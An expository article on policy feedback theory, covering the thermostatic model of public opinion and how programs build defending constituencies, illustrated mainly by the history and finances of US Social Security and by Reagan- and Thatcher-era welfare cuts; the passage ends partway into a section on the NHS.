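# Policy feedback: how programs build constituencies that resist reversal by public opinion

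## How opinion pushes policy back and how policy builds its own support

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, and through politics on the policy itself. A government that sets up a pension, a farm subsidy or a tax credit changes how much money some people have, what they expect to receive and which organizations speak for them. Those people may then vote, lobby and write to legislators with the program in mind. Political scientists began using the term in the late 1980s. They have traced the process mostly in the welfare states of the United States and Europe, but also in farming, energy and business regulation. Much of their interest is in why some programs last for generations under governments that would gladly end them, while others disappear within a year or two of passage.

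Studies of public opinion describe a thermostatic response. When a government does more of something, the public tends to want less of it than before, and when the government cuts back, the public tends to want more. Left alone, this response would draw policy back toward the amount that the middle of the public prefers, so a large new program that keeps its size must have overcome it. The usual explanation is a constituency, meaning people or organizations with a stake in the program who can act politically to defend it. Other explanations are possible, but seeing them requires comparing the research on public opinion with the research on how programs build support.

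### The thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, built his account of American opinion on a simple difference:

R = P* − P

P is current policy, which Wlezien measures as the money Congress appropriates. P* is the level of policy the public prefers, which he identifies with the median person. R is the relative preference, which is positive when the public wants more than it now has, negative when it wants less, and zero when it wants no change. If P* stays the same, an increase in P lowers R. Wlezien thought it "would border on the absurd" to suppose that people have a figure for P* in mind. They need only know which direction they would like policy to go, and notice when it has gone there.

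Since 1973 the General Social Survey, a national poll, has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of purposes. Wlezien subtracted the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little" and compared yearly changes in the result with yearly changes in appropriations between 1977 and 1991. No survey measured P*, the public's preferred level of spending, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for defense and optimism about the economy as a stand-in for social programs.

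Public opinion on defense spending moved much as the equation implies. A 1 percent rise in real appropriations went with a fall of 2.7 percentage points in net support for spending more. That estimate rests on only fifteen yearly observations, but it barely changed when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. The response on social spending was far weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1 percent, and it followed total appropriations for five areas (cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) more reliably than appropriations for any one of them. Wlezien attributes this to people hearing that a president has cut "social programs" but seldom hearing what happened to a particular budget line. He found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration. A single modest program may therefore grow for years without provoking a public reaction to that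 program in particular.

His results also imply that P* rises over time. Other things equal, the real spending the public wanted grew by about 4 percent a year for defense and 8 percent for social programs, faster than the economy. A budget could grow at those rates every year without changing R. Wlezien suspected that people want more public services as they get richer, but he did not test the idea.

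The equation describes only the public. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, extended the work to Britain and Canada and added the government's side, which in simplified form reads:

change in policy this year = b × (R last year) + other influences

The other influences include which party holds office. The lag exists because governments settle most of a budget in the year before it takes effect. The number b measures how far policymakers follow opinion. In the simplest reading, b = 0.5 means that a government closes half the distance between what it does and what the public wants. Soroka and Wlezien warn that a positive b does not prove that politicians listen, since politicians and voters may both be reacting to the same events. Wlezien's American data suggest that the fraction closed was well below one. Net support for social spending became more conservative through the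 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, and such long swings would not have occurred if Congress had promptly given the public what it asked for.

Soroka and Wlezien also describe where they expect the mechanism to fail. People need a competitive press to learn what governments do. Where several levels of government share a responsibility, as in a federation, the public receives several signals at once and may learn little from any of them. Cabinets in parliamentary systems control the legislative agenda, which makes it harder for legislators to correct a government that has gone further than the public wants. Politicians also have more reason to heed opinion on subjects that voters care about. According to Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, opinion behaves like a thermostat on partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about,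 but on issues of cultural shift it follows a long trend as values change and does not swing back.

### Policies that produce politics

In the thermostat model, P* may rise with outside conditions such as a foreign threat or prosperity, but the policy itself does not affect it. Research on policy feedback starts from the opposite suspicion. In a 1935 book on the tariff, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) recounts that other political scientists were slow to take this up and kept treating policy as a result of politics. Many of them began to study how policy shapes politics only when government had grown to handle a third or more of national income.

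Theda Skocpol did the most to turn the remark into a research program. Her 1992 book *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* examined the pensions that the United States paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. After Congress first loosened the rules, veterans organized and kept demanding better benefits. Skocpol drew two kinds of feedback from the case. A policy changes the capacities of the state, because the officials who administer it acquire staff, skills and procedures that make some later policies easy and others hard. It also changes social groups, including their goals and what they can do. The pensions won the loyalty of their recipients but turned other people against similar programs. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, a review of the field, cites Skocpol's finding that corruption in the veterans' system held back general old-age pensions in the United States for decades.

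Pierson's article reviewed four books, including Skocpol's, and sorted out claims that other writers had run together. He complained that it was "too easy to let a label substitute for an argument". The abstract of *When Effect Becomes Cause* names two main mechanisms. Policies generate resources and incentives, and they supply information and cues that shape how people see the political world. Later writers use the term "resource effects" for the political consequences of the money, time, skills or organization that a program gives people. They use "interpretive effects" for the political consequences of what people learn from a program about government and their own standing. Pierson expected both mechanisms to operate among government officials, organized groups and the mass public.

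The most obvious resource for officials is an administration that already knows how to do something. Pierson cites work by Margaret Weir and Skocpol on the Great Depression. Sweden had an established system of public works and little unemployment insurance, so it could readily create publicly funded jobs. Britain had established unemployment insurance but little experience with public works, and its ministries found it far easier to extend benefits than to build a works program. Pierson nonetheless judged the evidence at this level the weakest of the three, partly because scholars had not agreed on what makes a state capable.

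The evidence on organized groups was stronger. Several countries let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave every worker a private reason to join a union. Bo Rothstein found that membership in those countries rose quickly and settled at a higher level than elsewhere. Many would-be lobbies fail because people have little reason to pay dues when they will benefit from a group's work anyway, and this arrangement solved that problem. Policies can also mobilize their opponents. Earlier American regulation had usually dealt with one industry at a time, but the rules of the early 1970s applied to companies in many industries at once. David Vogel argued that this made executives aware of their common interests, and that they founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce to pursue them.

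Pierson thought policy feedback might matter most at the level of the mass public, which he found the least explored. He suggested that it could work through lock-in, where investments and habits built around a policy make it very hard to abandon. People choose where to live, what to train for and how to save on the assumption that a policy will continue, and each choice makes switching more difficult. Lock-in is hard to study because, where it is complete, nobody proposes an alternative and there is no conflict to observe. Pierson's solution was to compare a country where people had built their lives around the policy with one where they had not.

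Two decades of research on ordinary citizens followed, much of it on whether programs alter political participation. Campbell's review describes the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education, as having both effects. College gave veterans skills useful in civic life, and many felt they owed something to a country that had treated them so well. Cash welfare for poor families had the opposite result. The payments were too small to be a political resource, and recipients whose caseworkers seemed arbitrary came to expect the same of government in general. Recipients took part in politics even less than their incomes would suggest.

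Changing people's opinions has proved harder than changing their behavior. The welfare reform of 1996 imposed time limits and work requirements that most Americans said they favored, yet Joe Soss and Sanford Schram found that the public grew no warmer toward the program, its recipients or the Democratic Party, whose president had signed the law. Older Americans who took up a new drug benefit through private insurers after 2003 did not change their minds about the role of government in health care either. Campbell offers two reasons. The first is that attitudes rest on upbringing, party loyalty and group identity, which a change in program rules hardly affects. The second is that many people may not have known that anything had changed. This second reason applies to the thermostat model as much as to feedback, since both require the public to notice changes in policy.

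The particular mechanisms in this literature now run to dozens, and most belong to one of five families:

- Economic returns. People and firms invest money and learn skills to suit a policy, so that switching to another costs more as time passes. Where the returns are flat or falling, leaving is cheap.
- Social and political mechanisms. Recipients gain a stake and often an organization with which to protect it, and the wider public may come to like the program. Those who bear its costs can organize too.
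- Informational mechanisms. Officials and voters learn how a program performs, form a view of whether its recipients deserve help, and lose or gain interest in the alternatives.
- Fiscal mechanisms. A tax reserved for one program spares it the yearly contest over the budget, until the reserved money runs short and forces a crisis. Fast-growing programs can also crowd out others.
- Administrative mechanisms. Agencies and the professionals who deliver a service become skilled at it and lobby for it. An agency without the means to do its job produces visible failures, which discredit the program.

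Every family of mechanisms on the list includes some that strengthen a program and others that weaken it. Galvin and Thurston (2017) stress this point in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, which challenges politicians who assume that a good program will generate the support it needs to survive. Self-reinforcement is one of several courses a policy may take, and some policies never take hold.

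### Why "positive" and "negative" mislead

Scholars of policy feedback use "positive" and "negative" in incompatible ways. Wlezien uses "negative feedback" for the thermostatic process in which an increase in policy reduces the public's desire for more, which stabilizes the system. Galvin and Thurston use "negative feedback effects" for processes that cause a policy to unravel. Campbell calls an effect positive if a program draws people into politics and negative if it drives them away. Historians of the welfare state tend to call feedback positive when it keeps a program in place, while scholars of political agendas reserve the word for change that sets off more change. The historians would therefore describe a pension system that nobody has managed to alter in fifty years as a case of positive feedback, and the agenda scholars would describe it as negative feedback.

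Self-reinforcing feedback keeps a policy in place or strengthens its support. Accelerating feedback goes further: having a policy makes people want to expand it, not just defend it. The two are easy to confuse because pensioners gathered outside a legislature look much the same whether they want to stop a cut or get a raise. Self-undermining feedback occurs when a policy's own effects weaken its support and make repeal or overhaul more likely, for instance by imposing losses that its supporters had not foreseen.

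Self-undermining feedback and the thermostatic response can both appear in a poll as a drop in the share of people who want more spending. In the thermostatic response, the public's preferred level of spending (P*) stays the same, but policy has reached or passed it. After a large increase, for example, a person may say the government now spends enough on hospitals without having turned against public hospitals. The pressure for change stops once policy has adjusted. In self-undermining feedback, the program's results change what people want or who is willing to fight for it. A modest cut does not satisfy them, and the pressure may continue until the program is smaller than it was at the start, or gone.

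Public opinion tends to adjust thermostatically from one budget to the next, while a program's constituency may take decades to form. The public can therefore ask for a little less of a program each time it grows and still, over a generation, come to regard a much larger version as normal.

### A worked example

We can compare the two theories using invented numbers. Suppose that P* is 102 and policy stands at 100, so that R is +2 and people would like slightly more. The government overshoots and raises policy to 110, and R falls to −8. If the government then closes half of the remaining gap each year, it cuts policy by 4 the next year, to 106, then by 2 and then by 1. Policy drifts down toward 102, where 2 of the 10 added units remain.

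Now suppose people grow used to the program in the meantime, so that P* moves halfway to the new policy, to 106. R is then only −4 and the first cut is 2. Policy settles at 106 and 6 of the 10 units survive, although the government is as responsive as before. If organized beneficiaries can block any response, the cut is zero whatever the value of R. The table adds two cases, one in which the program's effects make people like it less and one in which having it makes them want more.

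| After policy rises from 100 to 110 | P* | R | Change next year | Where policy settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred level stays put | 102 | −8 | −4 | 102 |
| The preferred level moves halfway | 106 | −4 | −2 | 106 |
| Beneficiaries block any cut | 102 | −8 | 0 | 110 |
| The program undermines its own support | 98 | −12 | −6 | 98 |
| Support accelerates | 112 | +2 | +1 | 112 |

Such sums are not possible with real data, because survey researchers record R in percentage points, treasuries record P in money, and nobody observes P*. Wlezien noted that the three quantities share no common scale. Researchers have to work around this when they test statistically whether established programs weaken the public's response.

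Even so, the example shows three ways a program can escape reversal. In one, the public's preferred level rises. Recipients come to count on the benefit, other people come to think it proper, and the public objects less even though the program has not been cut. This is the most complete form of success because it leaves opponents little discontent to exploit. It is also the easiest to attribute to feedback by mistake. In Wlezien's estimates, P* rises by several percent a year for reasons that may have nothing to do with any particular program, so growing acceptance does not show that the program produced it.

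A program can also survive because something blocks the government from responding to public opinion, even though the public may want less of the program. Its beneficiaries have to make voting against it politically riskier than voting for it, but they don't have to persuade anyone of its merits. Any rule that lets a minority stop a bill helps them, as does lock-in, which can make a cut too disruptive to attempt even when the beneficiaries are few. This protection lasts only as long as the blocking power does. R is still −8, so a government that gets around the program's defenders would have public support for a cut.

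The remaining possibility is that the public does not notice the change enough to respond. If people in the example still believe that policy stands at 100, they will keep reporting an R of +2, and a government guided by its polls would enlarge the program further. The relevant factor is traceability, or how easily people can link a benefit or loss to a policy and to the politicians responsible. Low traceability protects a program from the thermostatic response, but it also lets an opponent remove the program quietly, because people who do not know that they receive something from the government will not organize to keep it.

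These routes leave different evidence, but not always different enough to tell them apart. When beneficiaries block a cut, R stays low for years while the policy does not change. R hardly falls after an expansion if the public's preferred level has risen, but also if the public has not noticed the expansion, so the two look alike in a poll. The difference shows when somebody publicizes the program's cost or proposes to abolish it, and people have to decide whether they want it.

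Even a rally to a threatened program is weak evidence of feedback, because the thermostat works in both directions. If a new government cuts policy from 110 to 90 while the original public's P* stays at 102, R rises from −8 to +12. Support for the program appears to surge, even though it has no constituency behind it and no one's preferences have changed. Better evidence is who defended the program and whether opinion, after the threat passed, settled at a higher level than before.

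## Social Security and the pensioners who defend it

Social Security, the public pension program of the United States, is the standard example of a program whose recipients became its defenders. Workers and their employers each pay a tax on wages, and retired workers draw a monthly benefit based on their past earnings. Survivors, dependents and people with disabilities can also qualify. In December 2025 the program paid benefits to 70 million people, according to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*.

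The Social Security pension began as one of seven programs in the Social Security Act of 1935. DeWitt (2010), in *The Development of Social Security in America*, writes that Congress was mostly interested in two of the others: unemployment insurance and old-age assistance, which gave states money for payments to the elderly poor. Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee objected to the large reserve fund the pension would accumulate, and a dispute over letting companies with their own pension plans opt out delayed the bill for a month. The final version covered slightly more than half of all workers. It left out farm laborers, domestic servants and the self-employed, and monthly benefits were not due to begin until 1942.

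### Why Roosevelt wanted a payroll tax

President Franklin Roosevelt insisted that a payroll tax on workers and employers fund the pensions, with no money from general revenue. His stated reason was that using general revenue would let legislators spend without limit and would lead to deficits later.

In private Roosevelt gave another reason. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re: Famous FDR Quote* (2005) reproduces a note by Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, of a conversation with Roosevelt in the summer of 1941. Gulick had suggested that the payroll taxes were a mistake. Roosevelt conceded the economic point but called the taxes "politics all the way through". He said they gave contributors a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, and that with the taxes in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".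 He also thought that contributing destroyed the "relief attitude".

Gulick recorded the remark six years after the law passed, so it is better evidence of how Roosevelt had come to see the tax than of why he chose it. Still, Roosevelt was describing an interpretive effect, in which people who had paid in would believe they had earned their pensions and nobody would look down on them for demanding payment. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, notes that the public sees the program this way. Experts object that today's workers pay for today's retirees and that benefits are only loosely related to what a person pays in, but their objections have not changed the popular view.

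### A pension with few pensioners

The payroll tax did not make the program strong at first. The 1935 law scheduled the combined rate on workers and employers to rise from 2 percent of wages to 6 percent by 1949. Congress cancelled every increase before 1950, in eight laws. In *Financing Social Security, 1939–1949* (2007), DeWitt, the Social Security Administration's historian, concludes that these freezes almost certainly left the program short of money over the long run. Legislators had no usable long-range estimates, and wartime employment brought in so much revenue that the increases looked unnecessary.

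In the 1940s, Social Security recipients had little to defend. The first monthly check, in January 1940, was for $22.54, and the law had no procedure for raising benefits as prices rose. At the end of 1947, the average benefit for a single retiree was about $25 a month. Even in 1950, DeWitt reports, more elderly people received old-age assistance than Social Security, and the average assistance payment was higher. A contributory pension is slow to gain a constituency because people must pay in for years before they collect anything.

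In 1950, Congress raised Social Security benefits by an average of 77 percent and brought ten million more workers into the program. Robert Ball, a leading figure in the program's administration, later said that the 1950 law may have saved contributory social insurance in the United States. *After Fifteen Years* (Pogge, 1952) reports that in 1951, for the first time, more older people drew Social Security than old-age assistance.

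### Administrators and letter writers

Pensioners may have been too few to protect the program in the 1940s. In *Policymaking for Social Security* (1979), the political scientist Martha Derthick gave administrators most of the credit for protecting it. Officials defended the pension during the Second World War and afterward promoted its expansion through the advisory councils that periodically reviewed it.

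An early example came in 1937, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who wanted a smaller reserve, persuaded the Social Security Board to sponsor a council jointly with the Senate Finance Committee. Arthur Altmeyer, the Board's chairman, wanted larger benefits. Both men got much of what they wanted in the 1939 amendments, which cancelled the next tax increase, added benefits for wives, widows and children, and started monthly payments earlier, in 1940.

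Administrative skill also made expansion practical. Pogge, who directed the pension bureau, quotes the Board as saying it could recommend the earlier start because its work on claims and wage records had gone well. Similarly, a 1954 law protected the future pensions of workers who became disabled, so officials had to determine who was disabled. When Congress took up cash disability benefits two years later, the administrative system for awarding them already existed. The benefits passed by what amounted to a single vote, so the easier administrative task may have made the difference.

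*Bringing the Constituents Back In* (2024) argues that accounts like Derthick's leave out the public. The article draws on letters in congressional files from the 1950s, when many ordinary Americans wrote to ask for higher benefits or coverage of their occupations. In 1956 women wrote to demand an earlier retirement age, and the Senate overruled its Finance Committee, which had wanted to grant it only to widows. Although nobody can trace a vote to a particular letter, legislators answered the letters, quoted them in debate, and departed from the planners' proposals where an affected group objected.

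Officials and letter writers had an advantage that later reformers lacked, because Congress could raise benefits without raising taxes to match. From the end of the war until the early 1970s, wages generally grew about 2 percent a year faster than prices, while the program's actuaries assumed that neither would grow. The fund therefore kept holding more money than Congress had expected. By DeWitt's figures, benefits rose 391 percent between 1940 and 1974, while prices rose 252 percent. In 1972 Congress also provided for automatic increases in line with inflation, starting in 1975. After that, pensioners no longer needed new laws to protect their benefits from inflation and only had to keep Congress from cutting them.

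### How older Americans became the most active voters

Andrea Campbell's 2003 book *How Policies Make Citizens* examines how the larger benefits affected their recipients. Older Americans were once the least active age group in politics. Campbell's 2012 summary of the book, *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, reports that by the early 1980s they had overtaken younger adults in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials. In the 1996 election, people aged 65 and over were 7 percent more likely to vote than those aged 35 to 64, and 27 percent more likely than those under 35. Twelve percent of the oldest group gave money to a campaign, compared with 9 percent of the middle group and 3 percent of the youngest.

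Campbell attributes the change to three effects of the program. Pensions gave older people a steady income and allowed them to stop working, which left them time for politics. Their income now visibly depended on government, so they paid attention to what government did. The program also made the elderly a distinct group that parties and organizations could recruit. When Campbell wrote her 2002 article, about half of all seniors belonged to AARP, the largest membership organization for older Americans. Its members were better off than other seniors, but poorer pensioners could meet each other and hear political news at thousands of senior centers and meal programs, many with government support.

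Richer people usually take a larger part in politics of every kind, but older Americans did not follow this pattern on Social Security. Campbell attributes this to how much they relied on the program. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of seniors got more than 80 percent of their income from it, while the richest fifth got 18 percent. Campbell used a 1990 survey that asked recipients whether Social Security had led them to contact an official, choose a candidate or make a donation in the past five years. Among the 235 respondents aged 65 or over, the likelihood of contacting an official fell steeply as income rose. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind first rose with income, partly because the poorest could not afford to donate, and then fell.

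These results have weaknesses. Few people had contacted an official, and the predicted chance of doing so was no higher than about 6 percent at any income. The estimate for income was too imprecise to be significant by itself and was significant only when tested jointly with income squared. The survey asked about contacting an official "to complain about Social Security Payments", which would include a pensioner whose check had gone missing. As Campbell acknowledges, some people write for help with an individual problem. The question about voting measured the reasons people gave for their choice, not whether the program had led them to vote.

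It is harder still to show that Social Security caused the rise in participation over several decades. The program reached nearly everyone in the same period, so there was no comparable group of older Americans without it. No one has distributed Social Security by lottery, as Oregon once did with places in Medicaid. Participation may also have risen because Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly, improved their health after it began in 1965, or because new generations with different schooling and voting habits reached retirement. The pattern by income is some evidence that Social Security mattered, because a general improvement in health would not explain why poorer pensioners contacted officials about the program more than richer ones did.

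When the Reagan administration proposed cuts to Social Security in 1981, older Americans sent a surge of letters to Congress, and the proposals soon died. The surge is good evidence that pensioners were watching and could mobilize, since schooling and health do not change in a few weeks and so cannot explain it. It does not show that the letters changed the outcome, because legislators may have had other reasons to reject the cuts.

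Campbell's claim that the program created a political identity for older people also needs some qualification. Millions of them had joined pension movements before the 1935 law passed. The best known, the Townsend Plan, promised $200 a month to everyone aged 60 or older, about twice what the average working American earned. Roosevelt told his labor secretary that Congress could not withstand the pressure without a real old-age insurance plan. Part of the constituency therefore existed before Social Security, although the program gave it a lasting interest to defend.

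Higher participation does not always help the politicians who provide a benefit. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that old-age assistance, the program for the elderly poor in the same 1935 law, brought elderly Republicans to the polls and cost Roosevelt votes in Republican-leaning counties. Campbell's review of the field also cites a study of eleven Western democracies by Julia Lynch and Mikko Myrskylä, in which older people who depended more on public pensions were no more likely than others to oppose cuts. This does not quite contradict the American findings, which concern political action rather than opinion. If nearly all older people dislike cuts, dependence may still affect which of them write to officials.

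### Paying twice

Social Security is hard to replace partly because pensioners defend it and partly because of how it is financed. It is largely a pay-as-you-go system, in which current workers' taxes pay for current retirees' benefits. Anyone who wants to move workers into private accounts has to find another way to pay those retirees. Political scientists call this the double-payment problem, and Paul Pierson used it to explain why the American system resisted privatization.

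Suppose there are three workers for every retiree and each worker pays $4,000 a year, which gives the retiree $12,000. If the workers start putting their $4,000 into their own accounts, no money comes in to pay the retiree, who still expects $12,000. To pay the retiree and fund their own accounts, each worker would have to contribute $8,000 a year. The government could borrow the $12,000 instead, but it would have to keep borrowing until it had paid everyone with a claim under the old system, including workers who had already contributed for decades. Later taxpayers would owe the debt and the interest.

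Supporters of private accounts reasonably reply that the government already owes those pensions, so borrowing to pay them only makes an existing debt explicit, and that workers who leave the old system will claim less from it later. Over a long enough period, the savings could offset much of the borrowing. But the borrowing begins immediately, and most of the savings arrive decades later, after the legislators who voted for the change have left office.

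The cost of switching also grows as a program ages. It would have been very small in 1940, when hardly anyone drew a benefit. The original plan was to build a $47 billion reserve by 1980 and pay a good part of benefits from the interest. Conservatives who distrusted the reserve helped keep it small in 1939 and through the 1940s, which moved the program closer to pay-as-you-go and made it harder for later conservatives to privatize.

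George W. Bush ran into this problem in 2005, when he proposed letting workers under 55 put up to 4 percentage points of the payroll tax into personal accounts in return for smaller traditional benefits. The full tax is 12.4 percent of wages, split between worker and employer, so almost a third of it could have left the system. Because Bush ruled out a higher tax rate and promised that nothing would change for people aged 55 or older, the government would have had to borrow. He had presented the accounts as part of a plan to repair the program's finances, but they would have made its cash shortage worse for many years.

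AARP campaigned against the accounts nationwide. It had supported Bush's prescription drug benefit for Medicare only two years earlier, so he could not easily dismiss it as an arm of the Democratic Party. Campbell notes that older Americans joined the opposition even though the plan exempted them. Narrow self-interest explains this only if they doubted the exemption would last. Some may have been thinking of their children, or may have seen the accounts as an attack on a program they believed in.

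Neither chamber of Congress voted on the plan. How much AARP and the pensioners contributed to that result is hard to say, because Senate Democrats were united against private accounts and had enough votes to block a bill, and the borrowing troubled some Republicans. But the double-payment problem and the pensioners' opposition reinforced each other. Bush needed to protect current retirees to have any chance with older voters, and protecting them made the transition so expensive.

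### Running out of money in 2032

The program's supporters have continued to win new benefits. In January 2025 President Joe Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act, which had passed both chambers with large bipartisan majorities. It repealed two rules that reduced benefits for people with pensions from government jobs outside Social Security, many of them retired teachers and police officers. Congress had adopted one rule in 1977 and the other in 1983 as part of laws meant to save money. Retired public employees and their unions reversed these cuts about four decades later, while the program was already spending more than it took in. The repeal comes closer to accelerating feedback than the defeat of the 2005 plan does, although the people affected would say they were recovering what Congress had taken from them.

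The 2025 budget law weakened the program's finances further. It gave people over 65 a temporary extra tax deduction and extended lower income tax rates, so retirees will pay less tax on their benefits. That tax goes into the Social Security trust funds. The Social Security Trustees report that the funds' reserves fell by $160 billion in 2025, to $2.56 trillion.

In June 2026, the trustees projected that the fund that pays retirement benefits would run out in late 2032. If Congress does nothing, benefits would then fall by 22 percent, cutting a monthly check of $2,000 to $1,560, according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). Disability benefits have a separate fund in better condition. If Congress combined the two, the money would run out in the third quarter of 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026).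 The program could then pay 83 percent of scheduled benefits, according to InvestmentNews' *Social Security fund depletion date holds at 2034* (2026).

This could be a case of self-undermining feedback. Roosevelt's rule that the program must be funded by its own tax helped protect it from politicians, but now threatens pensioners with an automatic cut. Their political strength has added to the danger because it discourages Congress from trimming benefits early and helps pass laws like the Fairness Act. Workers who expect to receive less than they were promised might also lose interest in defending the system. But the largest reason the outlook worsened in the past year was a lower assumed birth rate, which is unrelated to the program's politics. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), the long-term shortfall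 of 4.42 percent of taxable wages is the largest in nearly half a century.

Support for Social Security has remained high even as the program's finances have worsened. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive research organization, reports that 96 percent of Americans consider the program valuable and that 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats oppose benefit cuts. These figures suggest that the program is now protected by more than pensioners' ability to block legislation, since the public appears to want pensions at least as high as current ones.

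A rescue therefore looks more likely than a collapse. The loss would reach tens of millions of people at once, and they could easily trace it to Congress. Congress has also stepped in before, as in 1983, when it passed amendments that raised taxes and cut benefits four months before the funds would have run out. When the disability fund was running low in earlier years, Congress let the funds borrow from each other or redirected payroll taxes, according to the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). Sharing money between the funds now would delay depletion by less than two years.

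Since the 1970s, pensioners have been able to keep their benefits by blocking bills. But in 2032, when the retirement fund is due to run out, a deadlock would cut their benefits, so they will need a majority in Congress to agree on who pays. Legislators could raise the payroll tax, reduce benefits for people who have not yet retired, or draw on general revenue and give up the payroll-tax financing that Roosevelt thought would make the program safe. Senators elected in November 2026 will still be in office when the fund is due to run out.

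## Welfare cuts under Reagan and Thatcher

It is hard to tell from Social Security alone how much of the program's strength comes from its pensioners. The 1980s are a better test because two governments tried to cut many programs at once. Ronald Reagan, US president from 1981 to 1989, and Margaret Thatcher, British prime minister from 1979 to 1990, both believed that social spending was damaging the economy. Both faced weakened unions and divided opponents, and Thatcher's majority in Parliament could pass almost any bill she proposed. Still, some programs survived nearly intact, while others lost much of their value.

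### Why cutting is harder than expanding

Retrenchment means cutting a social program's benefits, coverage or guarantees. Pierson argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that it is a different political task from expansion because a cut imposes losses on a particular group while spreading its gains thinly. Suppose a government takes $50 a month from one million recipients and gives the savings to 100 million taxpayers. Each recipient loses $600 a year and each taxpayer gains $6, so the recipients have a reason to organize against the cut, while the taxpayers may never notice their gain.

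People react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Pierson cites psychological experiments in which people took larger risks to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain, and election studies in which dislike of a candidate affected behavior more than approval did. A politician who expands a program can claim credit for it, but one who cuts it mostly tries to avoid blame.

By the 1980s, welfare programs had gained constituencies that included pensioners, patients and public service workers. Unions and left-wing parties had done much to build the European welfare states, and many scholars expected benefits to shrink as those organizations weakened. Pierson thought these scholars had overlooked the programs' new constituencies.

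He names three tactics that lower the political price of a cut. The most important is to obscure it. Before voters can punish anyone, they have to notice that they are worse off, connect the loss to a policy and connect the policy to a politician. A government can interfere at each step:

- It can freeze a benefit and let rising prices or wages shrink its value, so that no single year's loss is large.
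- It can cut payments to hospitals or landlords, who then pass the cost on.
- It can leave the decision to local officials or an automatic formula, or delay the cut until after it has left office.

The second tactic is to divide a program's supporters, for instance by tightening eligibility rules so that only some recipients lose benefits. The third is to compensate people who might otherwise resist, by exempting current recipients or subsidizing a private replacement.

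### Social Security and aid to the poor

The Reagan administration's first proposal for Social Security used almost none of these tactics. David Stockman, the budget director, wanted quick savings to reduce the federal deficit and did not want to spend political capital "solving some other guy's problem in 2010". The plan, released in May 1981, would have saved about $45 billion, mainly by cutting benefits 25 percent for people who retired early, starting the following January. About 1.4 million people would have lost money with only a few months' warning. Reagan's aides had the health secretary present the plan as his own, but Democrats immediately attributed it to the president. The Republican-controlled Senate voted 96 to 0 against any "precipitous" or unfair cut.

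In 1983 Congress did cut Social Security substantially. The trust fund was close to running out, so doing nothing had become politically dangerous for both parties. A bipartisan commission worked out most of the package, which spread the blame. The amendments delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, brought forward scheduled tax increases, and made up to half of benefits taxable for better-off retirees. The income thresholds for that tax did not rise with inflation, so it would reach more people every year. Congress itself added a gradual increase in the retirement age from 65 to 67, beginning in 2000.

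Pierson cites projections that between 1985 and 2030 the share of a worker's former earnings replaced by the pension at age 65 would fall from 40.9 to 35.8 percent for an average earner and from 63.8 to 51 percent for a low earner, losses of about one-eighth and one-fifth. Pensioners, who had helped stop the sudden cut of 1981, did not stop this slower one, which fell largely on people still at work. Without a trust-fund crisis, later attempts to cut Social Security failed. In 1985 Senate Republicans passed a one-year freeze on cost-of-living increases by a single vote, but Reagan then abandoned the senators. After the stock market crash of 1987, he offered to negotiate over everything in the budget except Social Security.

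Aid to the poor was easier to cut in 1981, as might be expected, since its recipients seldom voted and were poorly organized. Congress tightened the rules for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families, and up to 500,000 families lost it. Close to a million of the 20 million people receiving food stamps were expected to lose them. Stockman had put the cuts into a single budget bill, so members of Congress did not have to vote on each one separately.

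The campaign stalled within a year. In 1982 Reagan asked Congress to cut another $1.2 billion from AFDC, and it agreed to changes worth about $100 million a year. No one in Congress sponsored his plan to hand AFDC and food stamps to the states. From 1985 Congress made food stamps more generous every year, and by 1990 the average benefit was over 10 percent higher in real terms than in 1980. AFDC recovered much less, because states set its benefits and no law required them to keep up with prices. State legislatures had been letting inflation reduce the value of those benefits since the early 1970s. Congress abolished AFDC in 1996.

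Programs for everyone were not always safer from cuts than programs for the poor. Unemployment insurance covered workers at every income level, yet the share of unemployed Americans receiving it fell from 50 percent in 1980 to 32 percent in 1988, partly because the federal government made it harder for states to borrow and the states tightened their rules. Few people with jobs thought much about the program, and the unions that had defended it were losing members. Medicare also took a larger proportional cut in Reagan's first three budgets than Medicaid, the program for the poor. Congress could reduce what Medicare paid hospitals without charging patients more.

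Disability insurance is an awkward case for any theory that depends on organized recipients, because recipients' defenders were mostly judges, state officials and a shocked public. The Reagan administration reviewed the rolls and had removed nearly 500,000 people by 1984. Recipients were scattered and many were very ill, but reporters found cases of severe hardship, including suicides. Courts overturned many of the decisions, and governors refused to carry out the reviews. The House voted 410 to 1 and the Senate 96 to 0 to curb the administration. More than 200,000 people got their benefits back.

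### The health service and the council houses

The National Health Service (NHS) treats everyone in Britain, mostly without charge, and Thatcher's more committed supporters disliked it on principle. In a report leaked in 1982, the government's own think tank considered replacing the NHS with compulsory private insurance. The government dropped the idea after an outcry, and Thatcher promised that the health service was safe with her. In 1988 she chaired another review, which again began with radical options and ended with an "internal market", in which parts of the public service would compete with one another.

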